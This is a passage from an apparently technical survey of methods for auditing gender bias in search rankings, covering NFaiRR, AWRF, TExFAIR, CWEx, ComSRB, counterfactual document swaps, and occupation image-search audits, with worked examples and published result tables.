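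In the example, two of the five documents are neutral, so the mean is 0.4 and the baseline is 0.4 × 2.948 = 1.179. Dividing by the ideal score of 1.631 gives 0.72. The example ranker scored 0.62, so it ranks the neutral documents lower than a random order would on average.

Rekabsaz and colleagues derive the same result, but the last line of their printed derivation also multiplies it by the cut-off *t*. That would make the baseline in the example 3.62, but the scale's maximum is 1. Their published baselines are all below 1, so they presumably calculated them without the extra factor.

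A single list that scores below the baseline is weak evidence against a ranker. There are ten ways to place two neutral documents in five ranks, and four of them score 1.018 or less, so a random order would score at least as badly as the example ranker 40 percent of the time. Only an average over many queries can show that a ranker tends to move neutral documents down.

### What the 2021 comparison found

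Rekabsaz and colleagues calculated NFaiRR for ten rankers on the 215 MS MARCO queries and on 30 queries from TREC's 2019 Deep Learning Track. The rankers included TK, a small neural ranker; RM3, a version of BM25 that adds words from its first results to the query; and AdvBERT, a BERT ranker that the researchers trained to ignore gender.

| Ranked list | MS MARCO, 215 queries | TREC, 30 queries |
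|---|---|---|
| Random order, whole collection | 0.971 | 0.971 |
| Random order, BM25's top 200 | 0.948 | 0.987 |
| RM3 | 0.782 | 0.986 |
| BM25 | 0.786 | 0.984 |
| MatchPyramid | 0.813 | 0.988 |
| TK | 0.831 | 0.970 |
| KNRM | 0.833 | 0.981 |
| ConvKNRM | 0.842 | 0.974 |
| BERT, 2 layers | 0.852 | 0.967 |
| BERT, 4 layers | 0.854 | 0.974 |
| AdvBERT, 2 layers | 0.915 | 0.986 |
| AdvBERT, 4 layers | 0.931 | 0.988 |

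On MS MARCO, every ranker scored below a random ordering of BM25's top 200 passages, although AdvBERT came close. If the score is read as average neutrality, BM25's top ten passages fell 21 percent short of full neutrality, compared with 5 percent for passages drawn at random from the same 200.

Much of this gap probably comes from the queries, because all 215 come from the 2020 pool of queries with strongly gendered results. For such queries, the top ten will tend to be more gendered than the other 190 candidates, however the ranker behaves in general. On the TREC queries, which weren't selected for bias, BM25 scored 0.984 against a baseline of 0.987. BM25 also placed second from last on MS MARCO but above both ordinary BERT rankers on TREC, although 30 queries with scores this close to the maximum aren't enough to order the rankers reliably.

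Relevance may explain some of the rest. Rekabsaz and colleagues also moved the passages that assessors had labelled relevant to the top of each list. On TREC, this brought every ranker to about 0.965, presumably because the labelled passages filled the top ten. A perfect ranker would therefore score about the same, which is lower than random order. On MS MARCO, it raised BM25's score by 0.023. First place carries 22 percent of the weight in a top ten, so the labelled passages must have an average neutrality of roughly 0.89, again below the 0.948 for random order. Passages that answer these queries seem to contain slightly more gendered language than other candidates. An auditor should therefore not expect a useful ranker to match random order exactly, and could report the score of a relevance-only ranking next to it, as Fabris and colleagues did for their stereotype measure.

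AdvBERT adds a classifier trained to detect gendered text from the vector the ranker uses to score a passage, and it trains the ranker to make that classifier fail. The fairest four-layer version raised NFaiRR from 0.854 to 0.931 but lowered mean reciprocal rank from 0.216 to 0.160. A milder version raised NFaiRR to 0.900 and lowered mean reciprocal rank only to 0.215.

NFaiRR results also appear to contradict the 2020 audit, in which BM25 leaned towards men less than BERT did. On the same 1,765 queries, *Measuring Bias in a Ranked List using Term-based Representations* reports that BM25 had the lowest NFaiRR of 11 rankers (0.723, against 0.779 for BERT). Both findings can be true, because BM25 may return more passages about a single gender while those about men and women offset each other more evenly. The paper cites Klasnja, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2022) for further evidence that ARaB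 and NFaiRR give inconsistent results. An audit that reports only one of these measures could rank BM25 as either the fairest or the least fair.

### Balance across the list

NFaiRR cannot reward balance between documents. Abolghasemi (2026), in *Evaluation of bias and robustness in search and conversational systems*, illustrates this with two lists of four passages for the query "who is the best football player". In one list the passages are about a man, a woman, a woman and a man, in that order, and in the other all four are about men. If each passage contains at least two gendered words, every passage has a neutrality of 0, so both lists have an NFaiRR of 0, even though men receive 56 percent of the exposure in the mixed list and 100 percent in the other.

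Whether the mixed list is fair depends on how people use it. People who scan the whole page see footballers of both genders, but those who open only the first result read about a man in either case. Rewarding neutral passages, as NFaiRR does, makes more sense for the second group.

Attention-weighted rank fairness (AWRF) measures balance across the whole list. *Overview of the TREC 2022 Fair Ranking Track* (2023) credits the idea to Sapiezynski and colleagues. It has three steps:

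1. Add up the position weights of each group's documents. A document can belong partly to several groups, in which case its weight is split between them.
2. Divide by the total to get each group's share of the exposure.
3. Measure the distance between these shares and a target distribution.

In the "how to become ceo" example, men have an exposure of 1.5 and women 0.431. Excluding neutral documents, men receive 78 percent of the exposure and women 22 percent. If the target is equal shares, each group is 28 percentage points from it.

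The score depends heavily on the choice of distance. Adding up the absolute differences (0.28 + 0.28) and subtracting the sum from 1 gives 0.45. The TREC track instead subtracts the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two. With base-2 logarithms, the divergence is 0.06, so the same list scores 0.94. A reader who sees "0.94 out of 1" would probably not guess that men received more than three times as much exposure as women.

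### TExFAIR

TExFAIR (term exposure-based fairness) adapts AWRF to word lists. Abolghasemi and colleagues introduced it in *Measuring Bias in a Ranked List using Term-based Representations*. It gives exposure to individual words, so a passage full of male pronouns counts for more than one with a single "he". The exposure of group *a* is

$$E_a = \sum_{i=1}^{t} \frac{n_{a,i}}{|d_i|}\,w(i)$$

where *n_{a,i}* is the number of words for group *a* in the document at rank *i*, and *|d_i|* is the document's length in words. Dividing by the total for all groups gives the group's share, *p_a*. For two groups with equal targets, the final score is

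$$\text{TExFAIR} = 1 - D \sum_{a} \left| p_a - \hat{p}_a \right|$$

Here $\hat{p}_a$ is the target share, and *D* is a discount for documents that mention no group. *D* equals the position weight of the documents with at least one gendered word, divided by the position weight of all documents in the list.

Without the discount, neutral documents would have no effect. Suppose the first nine of ten passages mention no gender and the tenth mentions only men. Men would have 100 percent of the gendered exposure, and the score would be 0, the same as for ten passages about men. With the discount, the score is 0.94, because tenth place carries only 6 percent of the weight. If the passage about men were first, the score would be 0.78. Abolghasemi and colleagues also found that scores without the discount changed sharply with the cut-off.

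Suppose each of the five documents in the example is 50 words long. The documents at ranks 1, 3 and 4 contain three, two and two gendered words, respectively.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Male exposure | (3 × 1 + 2 × 0.5) / 50 | 0.080 |
| Female exposure | (2 × 0.431) / 50 | 0.017 |
| Male and female shares | | 0.82 and 0.18 |
| Sum of distances from 0.5 | 0.32 + 0.32 | 0.65 |
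| Discount | 1.931 / 2.948 | 0.65 |
| TExFAIR | 1 − 0.65 × 0.65 | 0.58 |

Counting words makes the score depend on style as well as content. A writer who repeats "she" gives women more exposure than one who repeats the person's job title, and a single pronoun has more effect in a short passage than in a long one. Abolghasemi and colleagues see counting frequency as a strength, because they doubt that a passage with one female name can balance a passage full of male names and pronouns. That is reasonable for a reader who goes through both passages, but counting frequency is less clearly an advantage for an auditor who wants to know whom the results are about.

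### How far NFaiRR and TExFAIR agree

Abolghasemi and colleagues compared the two measures for 11 rankers on the sets of 1,765 and 215 queries. For each ranker, the correlation between the two scores across queries was between 0.34 and 0.55, which they describe as significant but not strong. They conclude that TExFAIR measures a different dimension of fairness.

| Ranker | NFaiRR, 1,765 queries | TExFAIR, 1,765 queries | NFaiRR, 215 queries | TExFAIR, 215 queries |
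|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.723 | 0.748 | 0.807 | 0.845 |
| MiniLM (cross-encoder) | 0.770 | 0.752 | 0.886 | 0.887 |
| BERT (cross-encoder) | 0.779 | 0.758 | 0.890 | 0.881 |
| SBERT (bi-encoder) | 0.788 | 0.764 | 0.894 | 0.900 |
| DistilBERT-KD (bi-encoder) | 0.791 | 0.768 | 0.915 | 0.904 |
| ANCE (bi-encoder) | 0.799 | 0.773 | 0.909 | 0.906 |

The table shows six of the 11 rankers, and the measures agree fairly well on them. Across all 11, the published averages for NFaiRR and TExFAIR have a correlation of 0.86 on the 1,765 queries and 0.95 on the 215. BM25 is an outlier that inflates both correlations, but they are still about 0.8 without it. So the two measures mostly agree about which rankers are fairer, even though they often disagree about a single query. The choice of measure matters more to an auditor who wants to find the worst queries than to one who only wants to compare rankers.

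The two measures differ more in the size of the gaps between rankers. On the 1,765 queries, the fairest ranker scores 0.076 higher than BM25 on NFaiRR but only 0.025 higher on TExFAIR, and MiniLM's TExFAIR score is not significantly better than BM25's. The neural rankers' advantage seems to come mainly from returning fewer gendered passages, and less from a better balance between men and women.

### CWEx

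Class-wise Weighted Exposure (CWEx), which Mousavian and colleagues proposed in 2025, combines neutrality and balance in one score. It needs a single label for each document (male, female or neutral), which can come from a language model or from people. The formula is

$$\text{CWEx} = \alpha N - (1-\alpha)\,|M - F|$$

where *N*, *M* and *F* are the shares of total exposure that go to neutral, male and female documents. The weight *α*, between 0 and 1, sets the importance of neutral documents. A list of neutral documents scores *α*, a list about one gender scores *α* − 1, and a perfectly balanced list with no neutral documents scores 0.

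In the "how to become ceo" example, *N* is 0.345, *M* is 0.509 and *F* is 0.146. CWEx is −0.22 with *α* at 0.2, −0.01 at 0.5 and 0.13 at 0.7. The sign alone is not very informative, because the lowest and highest possible scores depend on *α*. Adding 1 − *α* puts every score on a scale from 0 to 1.

The weight *α* determines how much CWEx rewards adding female documents relative to neutral ones. When male documents have much more exposure than female ones, replacing a male document that has an exposure share of *e* with a neutral one raises CWEx by *e*, whatever the weight. Replacing it with a female document raises CWEx by 2(1 − *α*)*e*, which is more than *e* when *α* is below 0.5 and less when *α* is above 0.5. Mousavian and colleagues suggest that searches about social roles or professional development may call for more emphasis on gender diversity, and scientific or regulatory searches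 for more emphasis on neutral language.

They tested four rankers using labels from crowd workers. The table gives the results for 20 of the 1,765 queries. The share of neutral exposure can be calculated from the published scores.

| Ranker | CWEx, α = 0.2 | CWEx, α = 0.5 | CWEx, α = 0.7 | Neutral exposure (calculated) | NFaiRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | −0.137 | 0.093 | 0.246 | 0.48 | 0.878 |
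| BERT-Large | −0.092 | 0.165 | 0.337 | 0.59 | 0.922 |
| MiniLM | −0.080 | 0.170 | 0.336 | 0.59 | 0.915 |
| TinyBERT | −0.111 | 0.155 | 0.332 | 0.60 | 0.926 |

The gaps between the three neural rankers are too small to matter with 20 queries. BM25 is last in every column and was also last on the sample from the 215 queries. On that sample, at a weight of 0.5, it scored 0.294, compared with 0.371 for BERT-Large. On Grep-BiasIR, all four rankers scored between 0.142 and 0.158 at the same weight.

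The last two columns differ far more from each other than the rankers do, so for these rankers the labelling method affects the fairness score more than the choice of ranker does. Crowd workers judged about half of the exposure in BM25's results neutral, but the same list scores 88 percent of the ideal on NFaiRR, which relies on word lists. The narrow background accounts for some of the gap, but word lists also miss many passages that people label as gendered.

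With more than two genders, Mousavian and colleagues would replace |*M* − *F*| with the gap between the most and least exposed groups. This leaves out every group in between. Equality also remains the only possible target, so an auditor who wanted to allow unequal shares would have to change the formula.

### Who sets the target

The audits of gender in text ranking described here treat equal shares as fair. *Comparing Fair Ranking Metrics*, by Raj and Ekstrand, lists two other possible targets: each group's share of actual or potential content providers, and its share of the providers of relevant documents. For an audit of representation, the equivalents are each group's share of the population or an occupation, and its share of the people relevant documents are about.

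The choice of target depends on what one thinks search results are for, which cannot be settled by measurement. In the "how to become ceo" example, women receive 22 percent of the gendered exposure. That is less than an equal share, but slightly more than their share of chief executives if that were 20 percent (an invented figure). The list would be acceptable to someone who thinks results should describe the world as it is, but not to someone who thinks they should show readers what is open to them.

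A target based on relevant documents depends on the judgments of whoever labelled them, so it is less neutral than it looks. It is also impractical for MS MARCO, where most queries have only one passage labelled as relevant, so the target would usually be 0 or 100 percent for any gender that passage mentions.

An auditor can also use the group shares among the candidate passages as the target. Like the random-order baseline, this separates the ranker's contribution from the collection's. However, a ranker that reproduces the group shares of a skewed collection would get a perfect score. This target suits an audit of the ranker, but an audit of what users see needs a target that does not depend on the collection.

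If a small group's target is 5 percent of the exposure, no top ten list can meet it exactly, because even tenth place carries 6 percent. Raj and Ekstrand note that a single ranking often cannot distribute exposure fairly, and some of the measures they review first average exposure over many rankings. But averaging over different queries lets opposite skews cancel, as it does with RaB. Averaging over several rankings of the same query avoids this if the system varies its results.

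Organisers of shared evaluations usually set the target for everyone. The TREC 2022 track averages the groups' shares among relevant articles with their shares in the world. For gender, according to Mousavian and colleagues, it uses equal shares instead of world shares. If 20 percent of the relevant biographies were about women, the target would be 35 percent. This target lets participants compare systems, but the organisers could have weighted the two parts differently. In *A Versatile Framework for Evaluating Ranked Lists in terms of Group Fairness* (2022), the evaluator supplies a target for each attribute, and the framework measures how close the list is to it at each rank.

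Raj and Ekstrand warn that this flexibility makes experiments harder to compare. They ran AWRF with two targets, equal shares and the shares in the full dataset. In their book recommendation data, the protected group was female authors, who wrote about 8 percent of the labelled books by the paper's counts, so the two targets were far apart. Across this experiment and three on scholarly search, the measures they tested often ordered the systems differently, and pairs of measures that agreed in one experiment often disagreed in another. They still recommend AWRF for single rankings because it can handle more than two groups, partial membership and any target, but they don't recommend a particular distance function. The published version, *Measuring Fairness in Ranked Results* (2022), adds an analysis of how sensitive the measures are to such settings.

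A later comparison, *Properties of Group Fairness Metrics for Rankings* (2022), shows that some measures differ less in special cases than they appear to. When every document is equally relevant, two measures that require exposure in proportion to relevance simply compare exposure. Bias-sensitive queries come close to that case if a passage about a woman answers the query as well as one about a man.

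AWRF can also be too coarse to detect differences between rankers. *Does Reasoning Make Search More Fair?* applied it to six re-rankers, three of which generate written reasoning before they rank. Across all settings, AWRF stayed between 0.33 and 0.35, while relevance varied from 0.25 to 1.00 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The paper concludes that reasoning neither improves nor harms fairness. But its equivalence test allowed differences of up to 0.05, more than twice the range of the AWRF scores. The overall score also seems to combine eight attributes, and ten articles can cover only a small part of the possible combinations, which would keep every ranker's score low and similar.

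The scores for single attributes vary more. The paper reports them multiplied by relevance. Dividing by relevance gives a gender score of roughly 0.90 for MonoT5 and 0.98 for RankLLaMA, both re-rankers that don't use reasoning. The paper cautions that the stability might not hold with a different target, such as one that requires strictly equal shares.

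## Comparing results for matched queries and matched documents

RaB, NFaiRR, TExFAIR and CWEx all depend on deciding which group a document represents, and both word lists and language models often get that wrong. An auditor can avoid this problem by changing the gender in either the query, a single document or every document in the collection, and checking whether the ranking changes.

### ComSRB

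Ratz and colleagues changed the query. Their measure, ComSRB (comparative search result bias), defines bias as how far a neutral query's results skew towards those of its male or female variant. If the results for "becoming a CEO" closely resemble those for "becoming a male CEO" but not those for "becoming a female CEO", the neutral query works almost as if it contained the word "male".

To put a number on the skew, the auditor has to measure how similar two ranked lists are. The example below uses rank-biased overlap (RBO), a common similarity measure, as a stand-in for ComSRB's own calculation:

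$$\text{RBO} = (1-p)\sum_{d=1}^{\infty} p^{\,d-1} A_d$$

Here *A_d* is the share of the top *d* results that the two lists have in common, and *p*, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly the weight falls with depth. The score ranges from 0 for lists with nothing in common to 1 for identical lists. When *p* is 0.9, each depth gets 10 percent less weight than the one before.

The letters in the table stand for passages in three invented top-five lists. For each rank, the last two columns show the share of passages that the neutral list and each variant's list have in common down to that rank. The bottom row averages these shares with RBO's weights, rescaled so that identical lists of five score 1.

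| Rank | Neutral query | Male variant | Female variant | Shared with male | Shared with female |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | G | 1.00 | 0 |
| 2 | B | C | B | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | C | B | H | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| 4 | D | F | A | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 5 | E | D | I | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Weighted average | | | | 0.81 | 0.33 |

The neutral results are skewed towards the male variant by 0.81 − 0.33 = 0.48. A skew of zero would mean they resemble both variants equally.

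The auditor can get this result without reading any of the nine passages. On a live search engine, comparing lists of links would be enough. The method should also be easier to extend to race than measures that rely on word lists, although "becoming a white CEO" is an unusual search and might mostly return articles about racial inequality.

Ratz and colleagues compared ComSRB with word-count measures on MS MARCO, using pre-trained bi-encoders and cross-encoders, and found that ComSRB depended less on how a query was phrased. This is probably because the three versions of a query share most of their wording. If the word "becoming" brings up odd passages, it does so in all three lists, and the subtraction removes much of the effect. But stability alone doesn't show that a score measures bias, since a constant score would also be stable.

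### What the gendered variants can distort

ComSRB assumes that the two variants mark the male and female ends of a scale, but they may not be equally far from the neutral query. Writers may say "female CEO" for a woman and just "CEO" for a man, much as the participants did when Kopeinik and colleagues asked them to write queries. The female variant would then retrieve a separate set of articles about women executives. The male variant would match few passages containing "male CEO", so it would retrieve the general ones, which the neutral query also returns.

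The neutral results would therefore be close to the male pole even if none of them mentioned a man. NFaiRR would give the same list a perfect score. A high ComSRB score could mean that the ranker associates chief executives with men, or only that people write about women executives as a separate topic. To find out which, the auditor would again have to read and label documents.

The wording of the paired queries can also affect the scores. "Maternity leave" and "paternity leave" are established phrases, while "parental leave for mothers" and "parental leave for fathers" add words to the neutral query, so the two pairs could easily give different scores. BM25 gives rare words more weight, so if "female" is rarer than "male" in the collection, adding it will tend to move the results further than adding "male". An auditor can test for this by adding the same words to queries for which gender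 should make no difference, such as "how to descale a kettle". Any average skew on those queries probably comes from the added words.

The two similarities are worth reporting along with their difference. A skew of zero could come from two similarities of 0.9, meaning the gendered words barely affected the results, or from two of 0.1, meaning both variants returned almost entirely different passages.

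In *Measuring Gender Bias in Information Retrieval Models*, Ratz (2023) found that word-count measures perform well only in certain subject areas, while irrelevant results influence list comparison more easily. If half of a list is irrelevant, the neutral query may look closer to whichever variant happens to return the same irrelevant passages. List comparison should therefore work best with an accurate ranker.

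Ratz also developed two other measures, one based on how a ranker orders a selected set of documents and one based on the vectors it produces for queries. Across five rankers, the measure for selected documents correlated strongly with the measure for search results. But within two of them, the correlation was absent or negative, so the measures can't simply replace each other. The query-vector measure correlated moderately with search-result bias across three rankers.

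She then fine-tuned rankers on biased user interaction data and measured their bias again. It rose in 10 of 13 measurements. If the measurements were independent and equally likely to go up or down, 10 or more would rise about 5 percent of the time, but several probably concern the same ranker. The effect was statistically significant only on the measure based on selected documents. Selecting the documents lets the auditor control what competes for each place in the ranking.

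### Matched documents

An auditor can also leave the query alone and change the gender in a document. In their 2024 monograph, Seyedsalehi and colleagues explain the principle: if two documents have the same content and differ only in gender, a neutral query should be equally likely to retrieve either of them. They measure departures from this as

$$\Delta = \left| P(\text{top} \mid \text{male}) - P(\text{top} \mid \text{female}) \right|$$

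where *P* is the probability that the version in question is the top result. Zero is fair.

Grep-BiasIR has suitable documents for this test. For the query "career opportunities nurse", one document is titled "Why Nursing is a Great Career Choice for Women", and the other versions replace "Women" with "Men" or "You". The text calls nursing a great career choice "for females" or "for males", and the neutral version omits these words.

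Chen and colleagues scored the three versions of each document with five bi-encoders, all small by current standards. Many documents received nearly the same score in every version. Where the scores differed, the neutral version tended to score above the gendered ones, and the male version above the female one. The pattern was the same for all five models.

The lower scores for gendered versions aren't necessarily a sign of gender bias. The query doesn't mention women or men, so a document "for women" is more specific than the searcher asked for. Adding "for students" might lower a document's score just as much. An auditor could check this by adding a fourth version with a word unrelated to gender. Comparing the male and female versions avoids most of this problem because both contain an extra word.

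The gaps between male and female versions are also smaller. Chen and colleagues report a correlation of 0.83 to 0.89 between the female-neutral and male-neutral gaps. If those two gaps vary equally, the standard deviation of the male-female gap is √(2 − 2*r*) times theirs, where *r* is the correlation. This factor is 0.47 to 0.58, so the male-female gap varies about half as much as the gaps with the neutral version. Most of the change in score seems to come from the presence of a gendered word, and less from which gender it indicates.

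It is hard to make versions of a document that differ only in gender. Chen and colleagues needed versions of equal length in tokens, the pieces into which a model splits text. The models represent "maternity" as one token but "paternity" as several, so the researchers added meaningless filler. In a document about "triggers of hair loss", they inserted "adult" to match the length of the male and female versions. They also removed documents in which the gendered word was a name. These edits let them trace the cause of the gaps inside the models, but the scores are for documents that differ slightly from those in the dataset.

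### From score gaps to rank gaps

Users see a document's rank but not its score, and the same score gap can change the rank a lot for one query and not at all for another. Suppose the other passages in a list score 80.1, 79.8, 79.7 and 79.6. If the male version of a document scores 79.9 and the female version scores 79.5, the male version would rank second and the female version fifth, reducing the position weight from 0.63 to 0.39. If the nearest other passages scored 81 and 78, both versions would have the same rank. To measure the effect on rank, an auditor has to put one version at a time into a realistic list and record its position.

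Published tests often rank the three versions against each other instead. In *Debiasing Gender Bias in Information Retrieval Models*, Sundararaman and Subramanian (2022) trained a small scoring layer on top of BERT, using one Grep-BiasIR topic at a time, and tested it on all seven. For the documents it classified correctly, they counted how often each version scored highest, excluding cases where the male and female versions tied.

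| Topic used for training | Male version highest | Female version highest | Neutral version highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex and relationship | 31% | 15% | 53% |
| Career | 31% | 13% | 56% |
| Child care | 16% | 30% | 53% |
| Appearance | 21% | 19% | 60% |
| Cognitive capabilities | 25% | 11% | 64% |
| Domestic work | 28% | 22% | 50% |
| Physical capabilities | 30% | 18% | 52% |

The first row is recalculated from the results for each topic, because the published averages add up to 110 percent. On average, the neutral version scored highest in 55 percent of cases, the male version in 26 percent and the female version in 18 percent. Chen and colleagues found the same order four years later with other models.

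Child care is the exception. BERT was identical in all seven rows, and only the scoring layer changed. Training that layer on texts about babies and parents was enough to put the female version ahead. The direction of a ranker's bias can therefore depend on a small amount of training data, and a result for one BERT-based ranker may not apply to another.

The individual percentages are less reliable. When the ranker trained on child care was tested on cognitive capabilities, the shares were 0, 14 and 86 percent. Seven documents would give those shares if the female version scored highest for one and the neutral version for six. The ranker was also weak, with an average accuracy of about 69 percent on topics it wasn't trained on, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The percentages also count only which version scored highest, so a lead of 0.001 counts as much as a lead of 10.

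Sundararaman and Subramanian then added a penalty for scoring the versions differently. The average gap between the male and female shares fell from 11 to 6 percentage points, but the female version was now ahead for four of the seven training topics. The penalty removed the overall lean towards men, but the ranker still often favoured one version.

### Swapping every gendered word in a collection

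Matched documents take a lot of work to write, and Grep-BiasIR covers only about 118 queries. *Measuring Bias in a Ranked List using Term-based Representations* describes an automatic alternative that works for a whole collection. The researchers replaced each gendered word in MS MARCO with its counterpart, so that "he" became "she" and "son" became "daughter", and swapped male and female first names. "Her" can correspond to "him" or "his", so they used its part of speech to choose.

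They then ran the same queries on the original and the swapped collection and compared the two rankings using RBO with *p* = 0.9. A ranker unaffected by gender should return the same passages in the same order, giving an RBO of 1.

| Ranker | 215 sensitive queries | Neutral queries from the 2020 audit |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.973 | 0.976 |
| MiniLM | 0.960 | 0.975 |
| TinyBERT | 0.952 | 0.971 |
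| BERT | 0.951 | 0.974 |

If two long lists are identical except that the first two results are swapped, their RBO is 0.90. If the third and fourth are swapped instead, it is 0.973. BM25's score on the 215 queries is therefore equivalent to swapping the third and fourth results for every query, and BERT's is equivalent to a slightly larger change than swapping the second and third.

Replacing "he" with "she" in a passage should have had almost no effect on BM25's results, because BM25 matches query words and these queries are supposed to contain no gendered ones. The small change may come from queries containing a word that is also a first name, such as "Madison", or from the comparison itself. Either way, BM25's score is a better reference point than 1. Measured as the difference from BM25's score, the effect of gender on the neural rankers is 0.001 to 0.005 on the larger set, which is negligible,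 and 0.014 to 0.023 on the sensitive queries. Gendered words may affect these rankers more on sensitive topics, although the paper doesn't report how much the scores vary between queries.

BM25 was the least sensitive to gender but, judging by its NFaiRR and TExFAIR scores, returned the most skewed results. These findings are compatible because a ranker that is insensitive to gender will reproduce any skew among the passages that match the query. Sensitivity to gender can also make results more balanced, for example if a ranker places passages about women higher when most candidates are about men. Abolghasemi and colleagues say they can't tell from their data whether the neural rankers' sensitivity contributes to their fairer results.

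RBO doesn't show who benefits from a change, so these scores aren't evidence of a preference for men. An auditor could get that evidence from the same two runs. If passages originally about men tend to fall when their gendered words are made female, and passages originally about women tend to rise when theirs are made male, the ranker favours men.

A swap also leaves some gender associations in place. Abolghasemi and colleagues give the examples of "nurse" and "babysitter", which aren't on the list but which a ranker may associate with women. A passage about a nurse may therefore still seem female to the ranker after "she" becomes "he". Other swaps produce nonsense, such as a pregnant man or a well-known person with an unfamiliar first name. A ranker might rank such passages lower because they no longer resemble normal text or no longer name the right person, and the auditor would count that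 as sensitivity to gender.

### Search quality for male and female queries

A ranker can also find better answers to questions about one gender than about the other. In *Addressing Gender-related Performance Disparities in Neural Rankers*, Seyedsalehi, Bigdeli and colleagues (2022) used a classifier to select 1,405 male and 1,405 female queries from MS MARCO. They measured quality by mean reciprocal rank within the top ten.

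| Ranker | Male queries | Female queries | Male advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny | 0.407 | 0.340 | 20% |
| MiniLM | 0.491 | 0.429 | 14% |
| BM25 | 0.278 | 0.228 | 22% |

With this many queries, the differences are too large to be due to chance. But the queries aren't matched, and the male ones may be easier. The five published examples of male queries all name a person, as in "how old is tom selleck?", while the female examples include "effects of being pregnant" and "what is mammogram screening?". A passage that gives Tom Selleck's age almost has to contain his name, but a passage about pregnancy can use many different words.

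Seyedsalehi and colleagues found evidence for something like this when they used BM25's formula to measure how many words each query shares with the passage labelled relevant to it. The overlap was generally higher for male queries. This largely explains BM25's gap, since BM25 ranks passages by the same formula. They suggest that neural rankers learn more easily from training examples in which the query and the relevant passage share words, and so learn to handle male queries better.

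To test this, they retrained the rankers on data in which male and female queries had similar overlap. One method paired each male training query with a female query of similar overlap and discarded the rest. The other used a language model to write additional queries for existing passages until the two distributions matched. Both methods significantly reduced the gap. Generating queries worked better and kept overall quality about the same. The gap nearly disappeared when the underlying model was DistilRoBERTa.

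The retraining experiment is better evidence than the original comparison because the test queries stayed the same and only the training data changed. It shows that relevance judgements can cause part of a quality gap, but not that annotators judged passages about women less carefully, since the difference in overlap could come entirely from the topics people searched for.

In the 2024 monograph, Seyedsalehi and colleagues describe this gap as a violation of individual fairness, the principle that a system should treat similar cases similarly. But their definition applies to queries of similar difficulty, and the queries compared here differed in difficulty. A closer test would ask the same question about men and women, such as how tall male and female basketball players are, and use passages with similar wording.

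### Does gendered wording change relevance judgements?

Measures of search quality are based on the assumption that the people who label passages aren't influenced by gender. Krieg, Parada-Cabaleiro and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Do Perceived Gender Biases in Retrieval Results Affect Relevance Judgements?*, using matched documents from Grep-BiasIR. They chose six queries, each with a relevant and a non-relevant document, and had 50 crowd workers rate the female and male versions of these documents from 0 (not relevant) to 3 (perfectly relevant).

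| Topic (expected stereotype) | Relevant, female | Relevant, male | Non-relevant, female | Non-relevant, male |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance (female) | 0.96 | 1.02 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Career (male) | 1.62 | 1.74 | 0.44 | 0.70 |
| Child care (female) | 1.74 | 1.64 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| Cognitive capabilities (male) | 1.70 | 1.88 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Domestic work (female) | 2.10 | 1.76 | 0.64 | 0.84 |
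| Physical capabilities (male) | 1.38 | 1.48 | 0.98 | 1.30 |

For five of the six relevant documents, the version that fitted the stereotype received the higher rating, though none of these differences was significant by itself. The largest was for the query "how to easily clean at home", where the female version scored 0.34 points higher (p = 0.053). Averaged over all six documents, the stereotypical version scored 0.13 points higher, which is about two standard errors if the ratings were independent. This is suggestive, but six documents are too few to generalise from.

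Krieg and colleagues found that ratings of the non-relevant documents differed in the stereotypical direction in only three of the six cases. But the male version was rated higher in all six, by an average of 0.22 points, or about three standard errors on the same assumption. The only individually significant difference, for appearance (p = 0.048), went against the stereotype. With 12 comparisons, one such result could easily be chance. The consistent male advantage is harder to dismiss as chance, though nobody predicted it and it doesn't appear in the relevant documents.

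The paper's introduction says that female stereotypes in particular seem to have a significant influence on judgements. The results don't support that, and the discussion section describes only a possible tendency. A follow-up with ten women and ten men found no significant effect of the rater's own gender, but it used just two queries and could have detected only very large effects.

If raters do prefer stereotypical versions, even slightly, relevance labels can't show whether a skewed ranking is justified. A ranker trained on the labels could learn the raters' preference, and it would then score higher on a quality measure based on the same labels. MS MARCO's labels come from editors writing answers, not workers rating relevance, so any effect there could be larger or smaller. An auditor who wants to defend a ranking as relevant should have some of the passages judged in both gender versions.

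## Searches for occupations compared with labour statistics

An occupation audit uses job titles as queries and compares the people in the results with the people in the workforce. Job titles suit this comparison because a title such as "chief executive" doesn't name a demographic group, and many governments publish how many women hold the job. Most of these audits study image search, because a photograph of a doctor is more likely to suggest a gender than a sentence about a doctor is.

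### The 2015 audit of Google Images

Kay, Matuszek and Munson (2015), in *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations*, set the pattern for later audits. They began with the 535 occupations for which the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) had figures, and narrowed these to 96 that translated easily into a search. "Police and sheriff's patrol officers", for example, became "police officer". They left out categories that combine several jobs, have no obvious search term, or usually go by gendered names, such as "tailor" and "seamstress".

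In July 2013, the researchers downloaded the top 100 Google Images results for each occupation. Three Mechanical Turk workers recorded whether each image showed women, men, children or people of unknown gender. The researchers used the majority label and excluded images without one.

The researchers also excluded some whole occupations, which left 45. "Dishwasher" mostly returned machines, and "baker" returned many people with the surname Baker. For "firefighter", the workers reached a majority on only 64 percent of the images, largely because most showed dark silhouettes in uniform, which some workers labelled male. Pictures for "hairdresser" often included the client. The researchers could have asked which person was the hairdresser, but workers might have answered with the stereotype the researchers were trying to measure.

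The audit found a modestly lower share of women in image results than in the occupations themselves. According to the paper, an occupation that is 50 percent women would have about 45 percent women in its images, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 38.9 to 48.2. The published odds ratio of 0.77 gives 43.5 percent, so the 45 percent figure seems to be loosely rounded.

Kay and colleagues also tested whether image search results exaggerate stereotypes, so that a job with 75 percent men has even more men in its results. A model with exaggeration fitted the data better than one without, but the difference was not quite significant (p = 0.06). If this exaggeration and the overall underrepresentation of women are both real, they add up in male-dominated jobs and roughly cancel out in female-dominated ones.

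The gap for a single occupation could be much larger than the average gap. *Fairness in Image Search* (2023) repeats some figures from the study, in which women were 11 percent of the images for "CEO" but 27 percent of US chief executives, and 25 percent of the images for authors but 56 percent of actual authors.

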